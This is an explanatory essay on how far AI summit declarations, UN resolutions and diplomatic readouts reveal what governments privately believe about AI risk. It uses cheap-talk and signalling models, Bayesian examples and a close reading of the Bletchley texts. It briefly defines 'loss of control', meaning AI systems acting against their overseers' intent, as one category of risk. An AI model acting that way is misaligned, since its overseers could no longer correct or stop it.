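# AI summit declarations and diplomatic statements as evidence of what governments believe about AI risk

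## What are these texts, and what would it mean for one to reveal a belief?

Since late 2023, governments have issued a series of joint texts about the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The first came from the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed a declaration there on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. South Korea, France and India later hosted summits that produced their own texts. During the same period, the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, passed resolutions on civilian AI and on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The United States and China published accounts of their talks about keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

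None of these texts binds a government as a treaty would, but commentators read them as evidence of what governments think. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a trade-press report from the first summit, describes Britain, the United States, the EU, Australia and China as all agreeing that AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". That reading treats a name on a list as proof of a belief, and how reliable it is depends partly on how the name got there.

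### Who writes them and what they oblige

A summit declaration is a non-binding joint text that governments endorse at a summit. Officials of the host government write the first draft and send it to the other delegations, who negotiate over it, mostly before any leader arrives. A government "signs" an AI declaration by allowing the host to list its name, with no physical signature needed, and the list may be every country that attended. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), for example, uses "we" to mean the attending countries. A ministerial statement works the same way, with ministers in place of presidents and prime ministers. At Seoul in May 2024, the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement had different lists of names, so a country on one list was not necessarily on the other.

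Hosts also publish documents in their own name, which readers easily mistake for agreed ones. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a statement by Britain as chair, and the other delegations did not have to accept its wording. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the second day of the same summit, reports that the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and a group of AI companies, recognised the importance of working together. China, which had endorsed the declaration the day before, is not listed.

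A readout is one government's published account of a meeting, written by its press officials, and the other side has no right to correct it. If the same sentence appears in both sides' readouts of a meeting, the governments probably negotiated it. A point that appears in only one readout is evidence about the government that published it and weak evidence about the other. In a joint statement, by contrast, both sides have agreed on the wording.

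UN resolutions follow more formal rules. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to Assembly procedure, a member state usually writes the draft and becomes its main sponsor. Other states may sign a form to co-sponsor it, which the guide describes as strong support. The sponsor then formally submits the draft, UN staff translate it into the six official languages, and delegations normally have it at least a day before they act on it. Many drafts go to one of the Assembly's main committees, such as the First Committee for disarmament or the Second for economic questions, before they reach the full Assembly, the plenary.

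If no state asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts the text by consensus. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions pass this way, and consensus means that no state found the text so disagreeable that it wanted a vote, not that every state agrees with every word. When a state does ask, the UN can hold a recorded vote, publishing each government's yes, no or abstention. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, with more than 120 other co-sponsors, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems went to a recorded vote, with 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining, according to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of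 artificial intelligence* (2025).

An explanation of vote is a short speech in which one state gives the reasons for its vote. No other government edits it, so it is often more informative than the resolution itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that when the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in 2025, its delegation objected that the text could lead towards "a global governance regime". This is an objection to the proposed remedy, so it doesn't show what the delegation thought of the danger.

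States can also enter reservations to a text that they have let through. According to United Nations transcripts, at a committee meeting of the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, Argentina's delegation dissociated itself from every paragraph that conflicted with Argentine foreign policy. It did not say which paragraphs those were, and a written note was to list them later. It would therefore be wrong to count Argentina as a supporter of every text that committee adopted without a vote, though the resolutions themselves do not record its objections.

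These texts create no obligations that a court could enforce. UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and only Security Council resolutions can be binding. Summit texts may still matter legally. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is studying non-binding agreements between states, and its special rapporteur cautioned in a 2024 UN report that such agreements may still have some legal effect. Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the commission, would reserve the word "agreement" for texts that contain some mutual commitment, which excludes a purely political joint communiqué. By that test, a bare affirmation that AI carries risks is not an agreement, but a promise to share the results of safety tests might be. The question is still open. In June, Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented five draft conclusions that the commission's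 drafting committee had adopted only provisionally.

### From a host's draft to an agreed text

When a delegation objects to a word, sentence or paragraph in a draft, it asks for square brackets around it, which stay until the objection is dropped or the words are removed. Allan and Chasek's *Texts*, a guide for researchers who study environmental negotiations, reproduces the temperature goal of the 2015 Paris climate agreement as it stood before the last round of talks. It had six bracketed alternatives, including "below 2 °C", "below 1.5 °C" and "well below 2 °C". Such a draft shows readers which options were under discussion, but usually not which government wanted which.

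When delegations cannot agree on an unqualified commitment, they often keep the verb but weaken it with "as appropriate" or "to the extent possible". Allan and Chasek interpret these phrases as a way out for governments that doubt they will comply or think the duty belongs to someone else.

The last step is often a silence procedure. The chair circulates a final text with a deadline, and the text passes unless someone objects in time. The EU and NATO use the method routinely, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in 2020, when the pandemic stopped delegates from meeting. Under the Assembly's rules (United Nations, 2020), its president sent the draft to all members with a deadline at least 72 hours away. A state objected by emailing the president a letter or diplomatic note, as IISD's *UN Bodies Formalize Silence Procedure for Decision Making During Pandemic* explains. The president then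 told all members that the silence was broken and could return the draft to its sponsors, and any revised version went through another round. Social Watch's *UN Monitor* (2020) points out that one emailed objection stops adoption, while supporters don't have to do anything. Silence therefore doesn't show whether a ministry agreed with the text or even read it.

An invented case shows where this process tends to end up. Suppose that a host wants five governments, its own included, to endorse a text, and that its draft has four sentences of rising strength:

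1. AI brings opportunities and risks.
2. Some of these risks could be severe.
3. People could lose control of the most advanced systems, with catastrophic results.
4. We will halt the training of any system that fails an agreed safety test.

The host would accept all four sentences. Two governments believe the third but will not promise a halt. A fourth government has large AI companies at home. Its officials privately think the third sentence is true, but they fear that endorsing it will invite regulation, so they bracket everything after the second. The fifth has no view on AI, but its minister wants to be in the photograph and would accept anything short of a promise. The strongest sentences the five will accept are therefore numbers 4, 3, 3, 2 and 3, and a text that needs all five to agree can include only the first two sentences.

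Five governments have now signed the published declaration, which makes a mild remark about severe risks. Four of them believe something much stronger, and the fifth has no particular view. A reader who took the text as a record of shared belief would be wrong about all five. The text shows the strongest wording that the least willing government would accept, which depends on its interests and diplomatic courtesy as well as its beliefs.

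The host can instead let the reluctant government stay off the list, restore the third sentence and publish with four names. A sponsor at the UN can likewise give up on consensus and call a vote. So the limit on what a text can say is set by the least willing government that the sponsor is not prepared to lose. In AI, that will often be a country with leading AI companies. The threat of a vote also gives objectors a reason to compromise. *Action Phase* points out that a delegation that presses a minority view too far may be outvoted, on a text without the concessions it had already won.

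In a 2005 United Nations report on reform, Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, complained that the search for consensus led the Assembly to "retreat into generalities" and that many decisions reflected only "the lowest common denominator of widely different opinions". Real bargaining is messier than the invented case because governments trade across subjects. A delegation may accept a warning it dislikes in return for a paragraph on funding. Holdouts also come under growing pressure as the others settle. Allan and Chasek warn that neither drafts nor final documents show which issues negotiators traded away at the last minute. The lowest-common-denominator rule is a good first guess about any one sentence, but the sentence may be stronger or weaker than the view the governments share.

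### Position, private assessment and willingness to act

Readers of these texts may hope to learn a government's official position, what its leaders and officials privately think, or what it is willing to do. The official position is what a government says in its own name. A declaration is fairly direct evidence of that, though a jointly agreed sentence may be weaker than anything the government would have written alone. The private assessment is what ministers, advisers and intelligence analysts would tell one another about how likely and how bad a danger is. Willingness to act shows in the money a government spends, the laws it passes and the restrictions it accepts on itself.

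A government's statements, beliefs and actions may not match. One government may call a danger grave in public while its analysts think it unlikely. Another may privately take the danger very seriously but do nothing because it expects its rivals to carry on regardless. A third may fund a testing institute as an inexpensive precaution against something it thinks improbable.

The question here is what governments privately think about AI risk, since that is what people usually mean when they ask whether governments "really believe" that AI is dangerous. Official positions are the evidence, and willingness to act is a check on the answer. A declaration reveals a private assessment only to the extent that a government without that assessment would have been less likely to endorse it.

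"The government believes" is shorthand. A trade ministry and a security agency may disagree for years under one prime minister, and an election can replace the people who held the belief while the country's name stays on the declaration. The British government's web page for the Bletchley chair's summary is now labelled as dating from the "2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government". Here, a government believes in a danger if the people who shape its AI policy give it enough weight in private discussions to plan for it.

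### Four dangers under one word

"Risk" in these texts covers at least four different things. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. An *accident* is an unintended failure, such as a faulty diagnosis or a false alarm, in a system that its operators can still switch off and repair. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the intent of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot stop or correct. *Delegation of weapons decisions* means that a state lets a machine decide whether to kill or to launch a weapon, which can be dangerous even if the machine works exactly as designed.

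A government can believe in one of these and dismiss another. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). That is an official position on delegation, and it does not show whether India's officials expect advanced AI to escape its developers. Russia sponsored a UN text on AI governance in November 2026 and has also said that it sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to the Russian news report *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (72news.ru, 2026).

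The vocabulary of these texts makes different dangers easy to confuse. The Bletchley Declaration distinguishes "misuse" from "issues of control", but a government that fears only misuse can still sincerely endorse a general sentence about the risks of frontier AI. The phrase "human control" is more ambiguous. In a text on nuclear weapons it concerns who decides to launch, while in a text on frontier AI it concerns whether anyone can still stop the system. The nuclear resolution of December 2025 covers both accidents and the delegation of decisions to AI. As quoted by the United Nations press service, the General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over command systems as a whole, including those that use AI.

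### The texts in order

The latest entry in the table below is a committee decision, and sources disagree about its details. The headline of Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) attributes the adoption to the General Assembly, but the Russian newspaper's summary names the Second Committee. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. Vedomosti and 72news.ru give the vote as 79–57 with 42 abstentions, and 72news.ru dates it to 24 November. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release of 25 November, gives 47 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the nuclear resolution or abstained.

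| Date | Text | Endorsers or vote | Notable absences or opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (US-led) | Consensus; more than 120 co-sponsors | None |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China |
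| 1 July 2024 | General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity (China-led) | Consensus; 140 backers, according to Vedomosti | None |
| 16 November 2024 | US and Chinese readouts of the Biden–Xi meeting in Lima | Two governments, separately | All other nuclear-armed states |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, United Kingdom |
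| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly resolution creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Consensus | None |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | No votes include the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries and organisations | United States and United Kingdom both signed |
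| 2026 | US and Chinese statements on AI | Two governments, each in its own words | All other states |
| 24 November 2026 | Second Committee draft on UN AI governance bodies (Russia-led) | 79–57–42, or 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes | United States and EU objected |

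## When can a statement that costs nothing carry information?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing to make and binds nobody. Summit declarations come close, since endorsing one takes only some officials' time and perhaps a minister's trip. Such a statement can still be evidence of what a government believes, even though a government that thought AI harmless could have endorsed the same text. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of the economics of costless messages, explains that listeners act on what they hear, and their actions affect the speaker. If a listener's mistake would also hurt the speaker, the speaker has a reason to be truthful, even if they would lie whenever lying helped them.

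Farrell and Rabin's "Cheap Talk" uses the example of a firm that wants to put a worker, Sally, into either a demanding job or an undemanding one, when only she knows her ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will describe herself honestly and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her performance, she will claim high ability whatever the truth is, and the firm learns nothing from her claim. Governments that talk about AI usually fall somewhere between these two cases, because they share an interest in avoiding disasters but also compete.

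### The Crawford–Sobel model

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled communication between parties whose interests are neither identical nor completely opposed. A sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, which is free to send, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Their interests differ by a bias, *b*, and both know its size.

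Suppose that government A has assessed the risk *r* of a new kind of AI, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). Government B, a rival, knows only that every value is equally likely. B chooses a level of caution *a*, also from 0 to 1. It wants its caution to match the risk, and its loss is the square of the gap, (a − r)². A wants B's caution to exceed the risk by a small amount *b* = 1/20, either because B's accidents could harm A or because caution slows a competitor. A's loss is (a − r − b)².

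A cannot credibly announce the true figure. If B took the number at face value, A would add 1/20 to it. B would learn to subtract 1/20, so A would add 1/10, and no exact number would be credible. A small set of rough messages can be credible if they are so far apart that A would rather send the right one than the next one up. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium, meaning a pattern of talking and listening from which neither side gains by departing, has this form, in which the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

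The intervals follow from two facts. When B hears that the risk lies in some interval, it acts at the midpoint, since every value is equally likely. When the risk is exactly at the boundary between two intervals, A must be indifferent between the two messages, or some versions of A near the boundary would do better by switching. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), notes for a graduate course at MIT, derives a rule for the cut-points from these facts, and it implies that each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, which is 1/5 here. If the first of three intervals has length *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1/5) + (*x* + 2/5) = 1, so *x* is 2/15 and the cut-points are 2/15 and 7/15.

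| A's message | Risk is between | B's level of caution |
|---|---|---|
| "The danger is small" | 0 and 2/15 | 1/15 |
| "The danger is real" | 2/15 and 7/15 | 3/10 |
| "The danger is grave" | 7/15 and 1 | 11/15 |

The first boundary shows why A has no reason to lie. At a risk of 2/15, A would like B's caution to be 2/15 + 1/20, or 11/60. The two lowest messages lead B to choose caution levels of 4/60 and 18/60, which are equally far from 11/60. A therefore prefers the first message when the risk is below 2/15 and the second when it is above.

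A fourth message is impossible because, even if the first interval had almost no length, the four intervals would need a total length of at least 0 + 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5, which is more than 1. For the same reason, two messages are possible only if 4*b* is less than 1. Once *b* reaches 1/4, A can convey nothing, and B chooses a caution of 1/2 whatever A says. At *b* = 1/20, the three messages reduce B's average loss from 1/12, its value when B learns nothing, to about 1/63, a reduction of about four-fifths.

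If government A wants its rival B to be more cautious, it can give precise reassurances but only vague warnings. B can trust A when it says "the danger is small", because A has a motive to exaggerate the danger and gains nothing by understating it. "The danger is grave" covers more than half of the scale, so B responds with a caution of 11/15. Even if the true risk is 1, A cannot persuade B of that with words alone.

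For a government with the opposite bias, one that wants others to worry less, the cut-points become 8/15 and 13/15, so its alarms are more precise than its reassurances. A warning about AI from a government that has leading AI companies and dislikes regulation therefore deserves more weight than the same warning from one with no AI industry, which might gain if the leaders slowed down.

The model differs from real summits in at least two ways. B knows A's bias exactly, whereas outsiders have to guess why a government might want to exaggerate. A also knows the true risk, but no government knows how dangerous advanced AI will be. The second difference matters less, because *r* can stand for the government's private assessment, which is what readers of declarations want to learn.

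In some cases in Wolitzky's notes, a receiver who hears separately from two informed senders can learn the whole truth by comparing their reports. If the reports disagree, the receiver can respond in a way that neither sender wants, which gives both a reason to tell the truth. Governments that negotiate a single text remove this check, since their reports cannot disagree. A declaration signed by 28 governments is therefore weaker evidence of what they believe than 28 separate statements would be.

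### Signals that cost something

If a statement is too easy to make to be believed, the speaker can do something difficult or expensive instead. The standard example is Michael Spence's account of education, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, sets out as part of a general theory. An employer cannot see how able a worker is but can see whether she has a degree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a degree raises lifetime pay by 10 units, and that the effort of earning it is equivalent to 6 units of pay for an able worker and 12 for a less able one. Only the able worker enrols, so the employer can infer ability from the degree. Sobel calls this a separating equilibrium. If the effort were equivalent to 4 units for both workers, both would enrol and the employer would learn nothing, which is a pooling equilibrium.

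An expensive act is therefore evidence of a quality only if it is a worse bargain for those who lack that quality. Two governments may spend the same amount on an institute that tests AI models, but the one that fears those models gets something it values for the money.

The political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to military crises in the 1990s and distinguished sinking costs from tying hands. A state sinks costs when it accepts a loss at once, whatever happens next, for instance by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges things so that it will suffer a loss only if it goes back on its word. The usual example is a leader who threatens war in public and would lose votes by retreating. Only a leader who is fairly willing to fight would run that risk, so the threat is evidence of that willingness.

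Researchers disagree about how much voters punish leaders who back down. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016), a review of research on diplomacy, cites experiments in which people disapproved of leaders who backed down from a threat, and disapproved more when the threat had been specific. It also lists many scholars who doubt that such punishment has much influence on real crises.

Signing an AI declaration costs a government nothing at the time, and a sentence such as "advanced AI may cause catastrophic harm" contains no promise that it could later break. A commitment with a date and a number would be better evidence, provided that people at home were watching whether the government kept it. A law that restricts a government's own AI companies would be better still. Spending is also evidence, but only if there is enough of it. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) argues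 that a state's arms spending gives its rivals little information if it is small compared with what the state might gain. Similarly, a modest testing institute may show only that the government took an inexpensive precaution.

A trivial cost does not turn a signature into a costly signal, even though an official has to defend the text and a minister may face an awkward question in parliament. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) adds to the Crawford–Sobel model a second channel in which misreporting carries a cost. As that cost shrinks, the model approaches pure cheap talk.

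### Reputation, threats and concessions

Diplomats have behaved as if talk can influence an adversary, though some scholars have concluded that only costly signals can. In earlier work that his review reports, Trager counted the inferences in British foreign-policy documents between the Crimean War and the First World War and found that about half came from diplomatic encounters. So officials learned from talk, or thought they did. Whether they were right is a separate historical question, but several theories explain how they could have been.

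In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), the political scientist Anne Sartori argues that cheap talk between states can carry information because they deal with each other repeatedly and benefit from a reputation for honesty. In her model, a state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed in the near future, so it has to fight more often to get its way. This gives states a reason to be honest, and others take an honest state's statements seriously. States still bluff when an issue is worth the risk of being caught but not worth fighting over.

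Her argument depends on bluffs being discovered soon enough for the speaker to care. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study of international conflict, found that a state's past actions are closely linked to whether others later start disputes with it. Governments seem to keep track of one another's conduct, though the study looked at reputations for standing firm rather than for telling the truth.

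Statements about AI risk are hard to expose as bluffs. If a government says that AI could be catastrophic and no catastrophe happens, that doesn't show it was insincere, because it only said "could". The leaders who endorsed the text may also have left office before anyone could check. Sartori's condition is easier to meet for statements about conduct. A government that says it will share safety-test results, and doesn't, damages its credibility within a year or two. But promises about secret military systems are hard to check.

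Trager's theory of threats depends on how the threatened state reacts in the short term. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately, and in private, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The German public did not hear the reply and Germany had not mobilised any troops, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager argues that the reply was credible because it put Germany's relations with Russia at risk. A state that feels threatened can arm, find new allies or strike first, and Germany would not have risked that if it cared little about Austria.

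In game theory, a signal is costless if sending it is free, even if other people's reactions to it harm the sender. In the example from Trager's review, a signal that costs $100 to send is costly, while a free signal that leads someone else to take $100 from the sender is costless. A free statement can therefore carry information if it provokes a reaction that an insincere speaker would want to avoid. The reaction must be neither too likely nor too unlikely. If the other side would probably respond to a threat by preparing for war, a determined state does better to keep quiet. If the other side would probably give in, even a state that is bluffing has a reason to threaten, so threats carry no information.

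Most endorsements of AI declarations provoke nobody. States don't rearm or change their alliances because another state has agreed that AI carries serious risks. Governments with large AI companies are the most likely to face a reaction, because the companies' executives and investors may fear regulation, but a general sentence in a summit text would provoke even them only mildly. Refusing to endorse can annoy the host and disappoint allies, so a refusal meets Trager's condition more easily than a signature.

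Conceding a point can be as informative as making a threat. When Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, he set aside their dispute over Laos and insisted on Berlin. Trager (2010) argues in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that admitting one issue is less important makes the claim about the other more credible. In his worked example, a state makes demands on two issues, and the other side thinks each has a 60 per cent chance of being worth a war to that state. If the state says that only the first issue matters, the other side becomes certain that it would fight over that issue.

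Getting everything peacefully is worth 50 to the state, and war is worth 20. Losing an issue it cares about lowers its payoff by 35, and losing one it doesn't care about lowers it by 5. A state that cares about only one issue and says so gets that issue and gives up the other, which is worth 50 − 5 = 45. If it claims to care about both, the other side gives in completely 64 per cent of the time and refuses everything 36 per cent of the time, which leads to war. Lying is therefore worth about 39 on average, so the state is better off telling the truth.

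A state that cares about neither issue does better by claiming that both matter, because it can back down if the other side refuses. That claim is therefore less reliable than "only this one matters". States make it when they care about both issues (36 per cent of cases) or neither (16 per cent), so a listener who hears it should put the chance that the state would fight unless it wins both at 69 per cent (36/52).

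An AI declaration is like a statement that two issues both matter, without showing which one the speaker cares about more. Declarations list issues such as misuse, loss of control, discrimination and unequal access, and no signatory admits that any of them is unimportant to it. Governments have to make such admissions when they bargain over a draft, but they seldom publish records of the bargaining. When a government speaks for itself, in an explanation of vote or a readout of a meeting, it has to choose which issues to include.

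A ranking can be informative even from a speaker who always wants the same thing. Wolitzky describes a model by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants only to sell one of them. The buyer would learn nothing if the seller praised both. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer can believe it, because the seller does not mind which one sells, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a government that always wants to appear responsible might reveal something by saying that it worries more about AI-designed weapons than about loss of control. Wolitzky cautions that the seller in this model has no stake in which good the buyer picks, and that a slight preference might be enough to determine what the seller says. This caution applies strongly to governments. A government has such a preference if it can blame misuse on terrorists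 but would have to blame loss of control on its own companies.

### Would an unworried government say the same?

Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. Sally's claim about her ability is self-signalling if the wrong job would make her unhappy, but not if she would want the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays more. Listeners can always ignore cheap talk, and the formal theory doesn't rule this out. Farrell and Rabin think that in practice people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

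The sentence "we take the risks of AI very seriously" carries little information about what a government believes, because a government that privately thinks the risks are small may also have reasons to say it. It may want voters to feel protected, or it may want an invitation to the next summit, where others will discuss investment and access to computing power. If it is behind in AI, it may hope that those ahead will slow down.

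A statement about what a government will do faces a further test, which is whether the government would want to carry out the plan once others believed it. Farrell and Rabin call a statement that passes this test self-committing. Suppose two governments each say "we will hold back if you do". If each would most like to race ahead while the other holds back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise is empty because neither has any reason to keep it.

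If each government would prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, the situation is a stag hunt. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both chase rabbits. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt it prefers to join in. But the promise is not self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to chase rabbits also wants the other to hunt the stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise is not credible. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talk would often get the hunters to cooperate anyway. A joint promise of restraint on AI therefore means most if the governments would prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, which is what an outsider is usually trying to find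 out.

Cheap talk works well for coordination, such as naming an office for another government to call after an AI accident, because neither government gains from misdirecting the call. But the arrangement shows only that both governments think an accident is possible. They may disagree about how likely or how serious it would be.

### How far one signature should move an estimate

These arguments can be put into numbers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its simplest form it uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

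*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the government holds the belief, divided by its probability if the government doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the act is no evidence either way.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government is seriously worried about AI, and a summit host invites that government to endorse a declaration warning of severe risks. It has a 95 per cent chance of signing if it is worried, and still an 85 per cent chance if it is not, because its allies are signing and refusal would be rude. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so a signature raises the odds that the government is worried from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 0.48. The observer's estimate therefore rises from 30 per cent to about 32 per cent.

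The important figure is the 85 per cent chance that an unworried government would sign. If that chance were 50 per cent, the estimate would rise to about 45 per cent. Disputes over whether declarations show belief are often disputes about this number, which nobody can observe directly. It should be lower for a government with good reasons to stay away, such as a powerful AI industry or a general dislike of international texts, so the same signature can be stronger evidence about one government than about another. A refusal is rarer and can shift the estimate further.

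Repeated signatures from one government are rarely independent pieces of evidence. A government that signs the first text out of courtesy will probably sign the next four for the same reason, so the later signatures add almost nothing. If five endorsements were independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.12 each, they would raise the estimate that a government is worried from 30 to about 43 per cent. A single act with real drawbacks for the government can be stronger evidence. If 60 per cent of worried governments would pass a law restricting their own AI companies, and only 10 per cent of unworried ones would, passing it raises the estimate from 30 to 72 per cent.

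### Agreements that ask for little

The 85 per cent is high partly because of how governments design agreements. In the related case of treaties, scholars had observed that states mostly keep their commitments, and had concluded that punishing violations was less important than people thought. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) replies that most treaties ask states for only modest departures from what they would have done anyway. It calls the size of that departure the depth of cooperation. Deeper agreements make cheating more profitable, so states would need stronger enforcement to keep them, and high compliance with shallow treaties is no evidence that states would comply with deep ones.

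An invented case shows how selection can mislead an observer. Ten governments already plan to spend between 1 million and 10 million dollars a year on testing AI models, each a different whole number of millions. A new text sets a minimum of 3 million for its members. The eight governments that already planned to spend that much join and comply, so an observer could wrongly credit the text for their spending. Membership still distinguishes these eight from the two that planned to spend less. If the text set no minimum, all ten could join, and membership would no longer distinguish the government that spends 1 million from the one that spends 10 million.

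Selection therefore works in two ways. Governments choose the agreements that suit them, and hosts, as in the invented five-government negotiation, cut whatever would deter a government they want to sign. Both affect summit declarations on AI, which usually have almost no depth. Fewer governments would sign a promise to halt the training of any model that fails an agreed safety test, but each signature would be much better evidence of what that government believes.

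The objection is strongest against counting names. It is weaker against wording, because governments can sometimes choose between phrases that have different consequences. Such a choice can be informative even when it is free, as an example from commerce shows. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of 100 dollars attracted offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than other items did, but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. Sellers who want a quick sale accept the lower offers, and sellers who would rather wait avoid round numbers, so the listed price reveals how much a seller wants to sell quickly.

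A phrase in a diplomatic text can work the same way if using it brings both a gain and a loss. A government that adds "loss of control" to its own speech unprompted may win credit from people who fear AI, but it also gives its opponents and regulators a phrase to quote back at it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 per cent of worried governments would add the phrase and only 5 per cent of unworried ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing the phrase would raise the estimated probability that the government is worried from 30 to 63 per cent. Leaving the phrase out would show very little, since most worried governments would leave it out too. The government must also have chosen the phrase itself, and in a joint text it may have come from the host or another delegation.

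Changes in a government's statements over time can also help show what it believes. Some governments sign nearly everything, and some avoid words that might alarm investors. These habits distort comparisons between governments, but they matter much less when comparing one government's later statement with its earlier one. If a government used to warn of catastrophic harm and now speaks only of opportunity, its usual habits do not explain the change. A new belief might, but so might an election, a trade dispute, a different summit host with a different draft, or a domestic company that has begun to lead the field. An observer has to rule these out before treating the change as evidence of belief.

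A phrase also becomes less informative as it spreads. The first government to warn of a danger in an official text takes a small risk of embarrassment. Once the warning is in several agreed texts, diplomats can copy it without asking their ministers, and a government that repeats it may just be reusing the last document's wording.

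## What did governments agree to at Bletchley and Seoul, and who left which words unsigned?

Bletchley was the first AI summit, so no signatory could claim that its declaration only repeated an earlier summit's wording. Britain chose the subject. According to the UK government's chair's summary, it published five objectives for the summit on 4 September 2023, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. On 25 October it published a discussion paper on those risks, which was cautious about loss of control. Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported that the paper called the scenario in which AI systems act to increase their own control "controversial" and the findings behind it "hotly disputed". The paper also described keeping AI systems from pursuing unintended goals as an unsolved research problem. A week later, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration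 that included a sentence about control.

Delegations had settled the declaration's text before most of the discussion at Bletchley, so it cannot reflect much that ministers learned there. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from the first day, quotes the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, welcoming the agreement "as we begin 2 days of vitally important discussions". In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, the government credited talks in the preceding weeks with informing the summit's conclusions. Neither document shows which delegation proposed, softened or resisted any particular phrase.

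A few omissions suggest what the delegations could not agree on. The declaration does not mention open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, although delegates argued about them. Taking either side would probably have led at least one government not to sign. *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (Tang, 2023), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the French government "fought hard for open source". China's delegate also defended the open release of models, according to *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023). The chair's summary records that participants saw open models both as a particular safety risk and as a source of innovation and transparency.

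The same summary lists proposals stronger than anything in the declaration. Some participants wanted governments to presume models dangerous until their developers had proved them safe. Others wanted voluntary commitments turned into law, or an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants included company executives and academics as well as ministers, so these proposals can't be attributed to any government.

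### What the Bletchley sentences assert

Two sentences matter most as evidence of what governments believe. In the first, the signatories state that substantial risks "may arise" from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that an AI system does what people intend. In the second, they state that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of frontier models.

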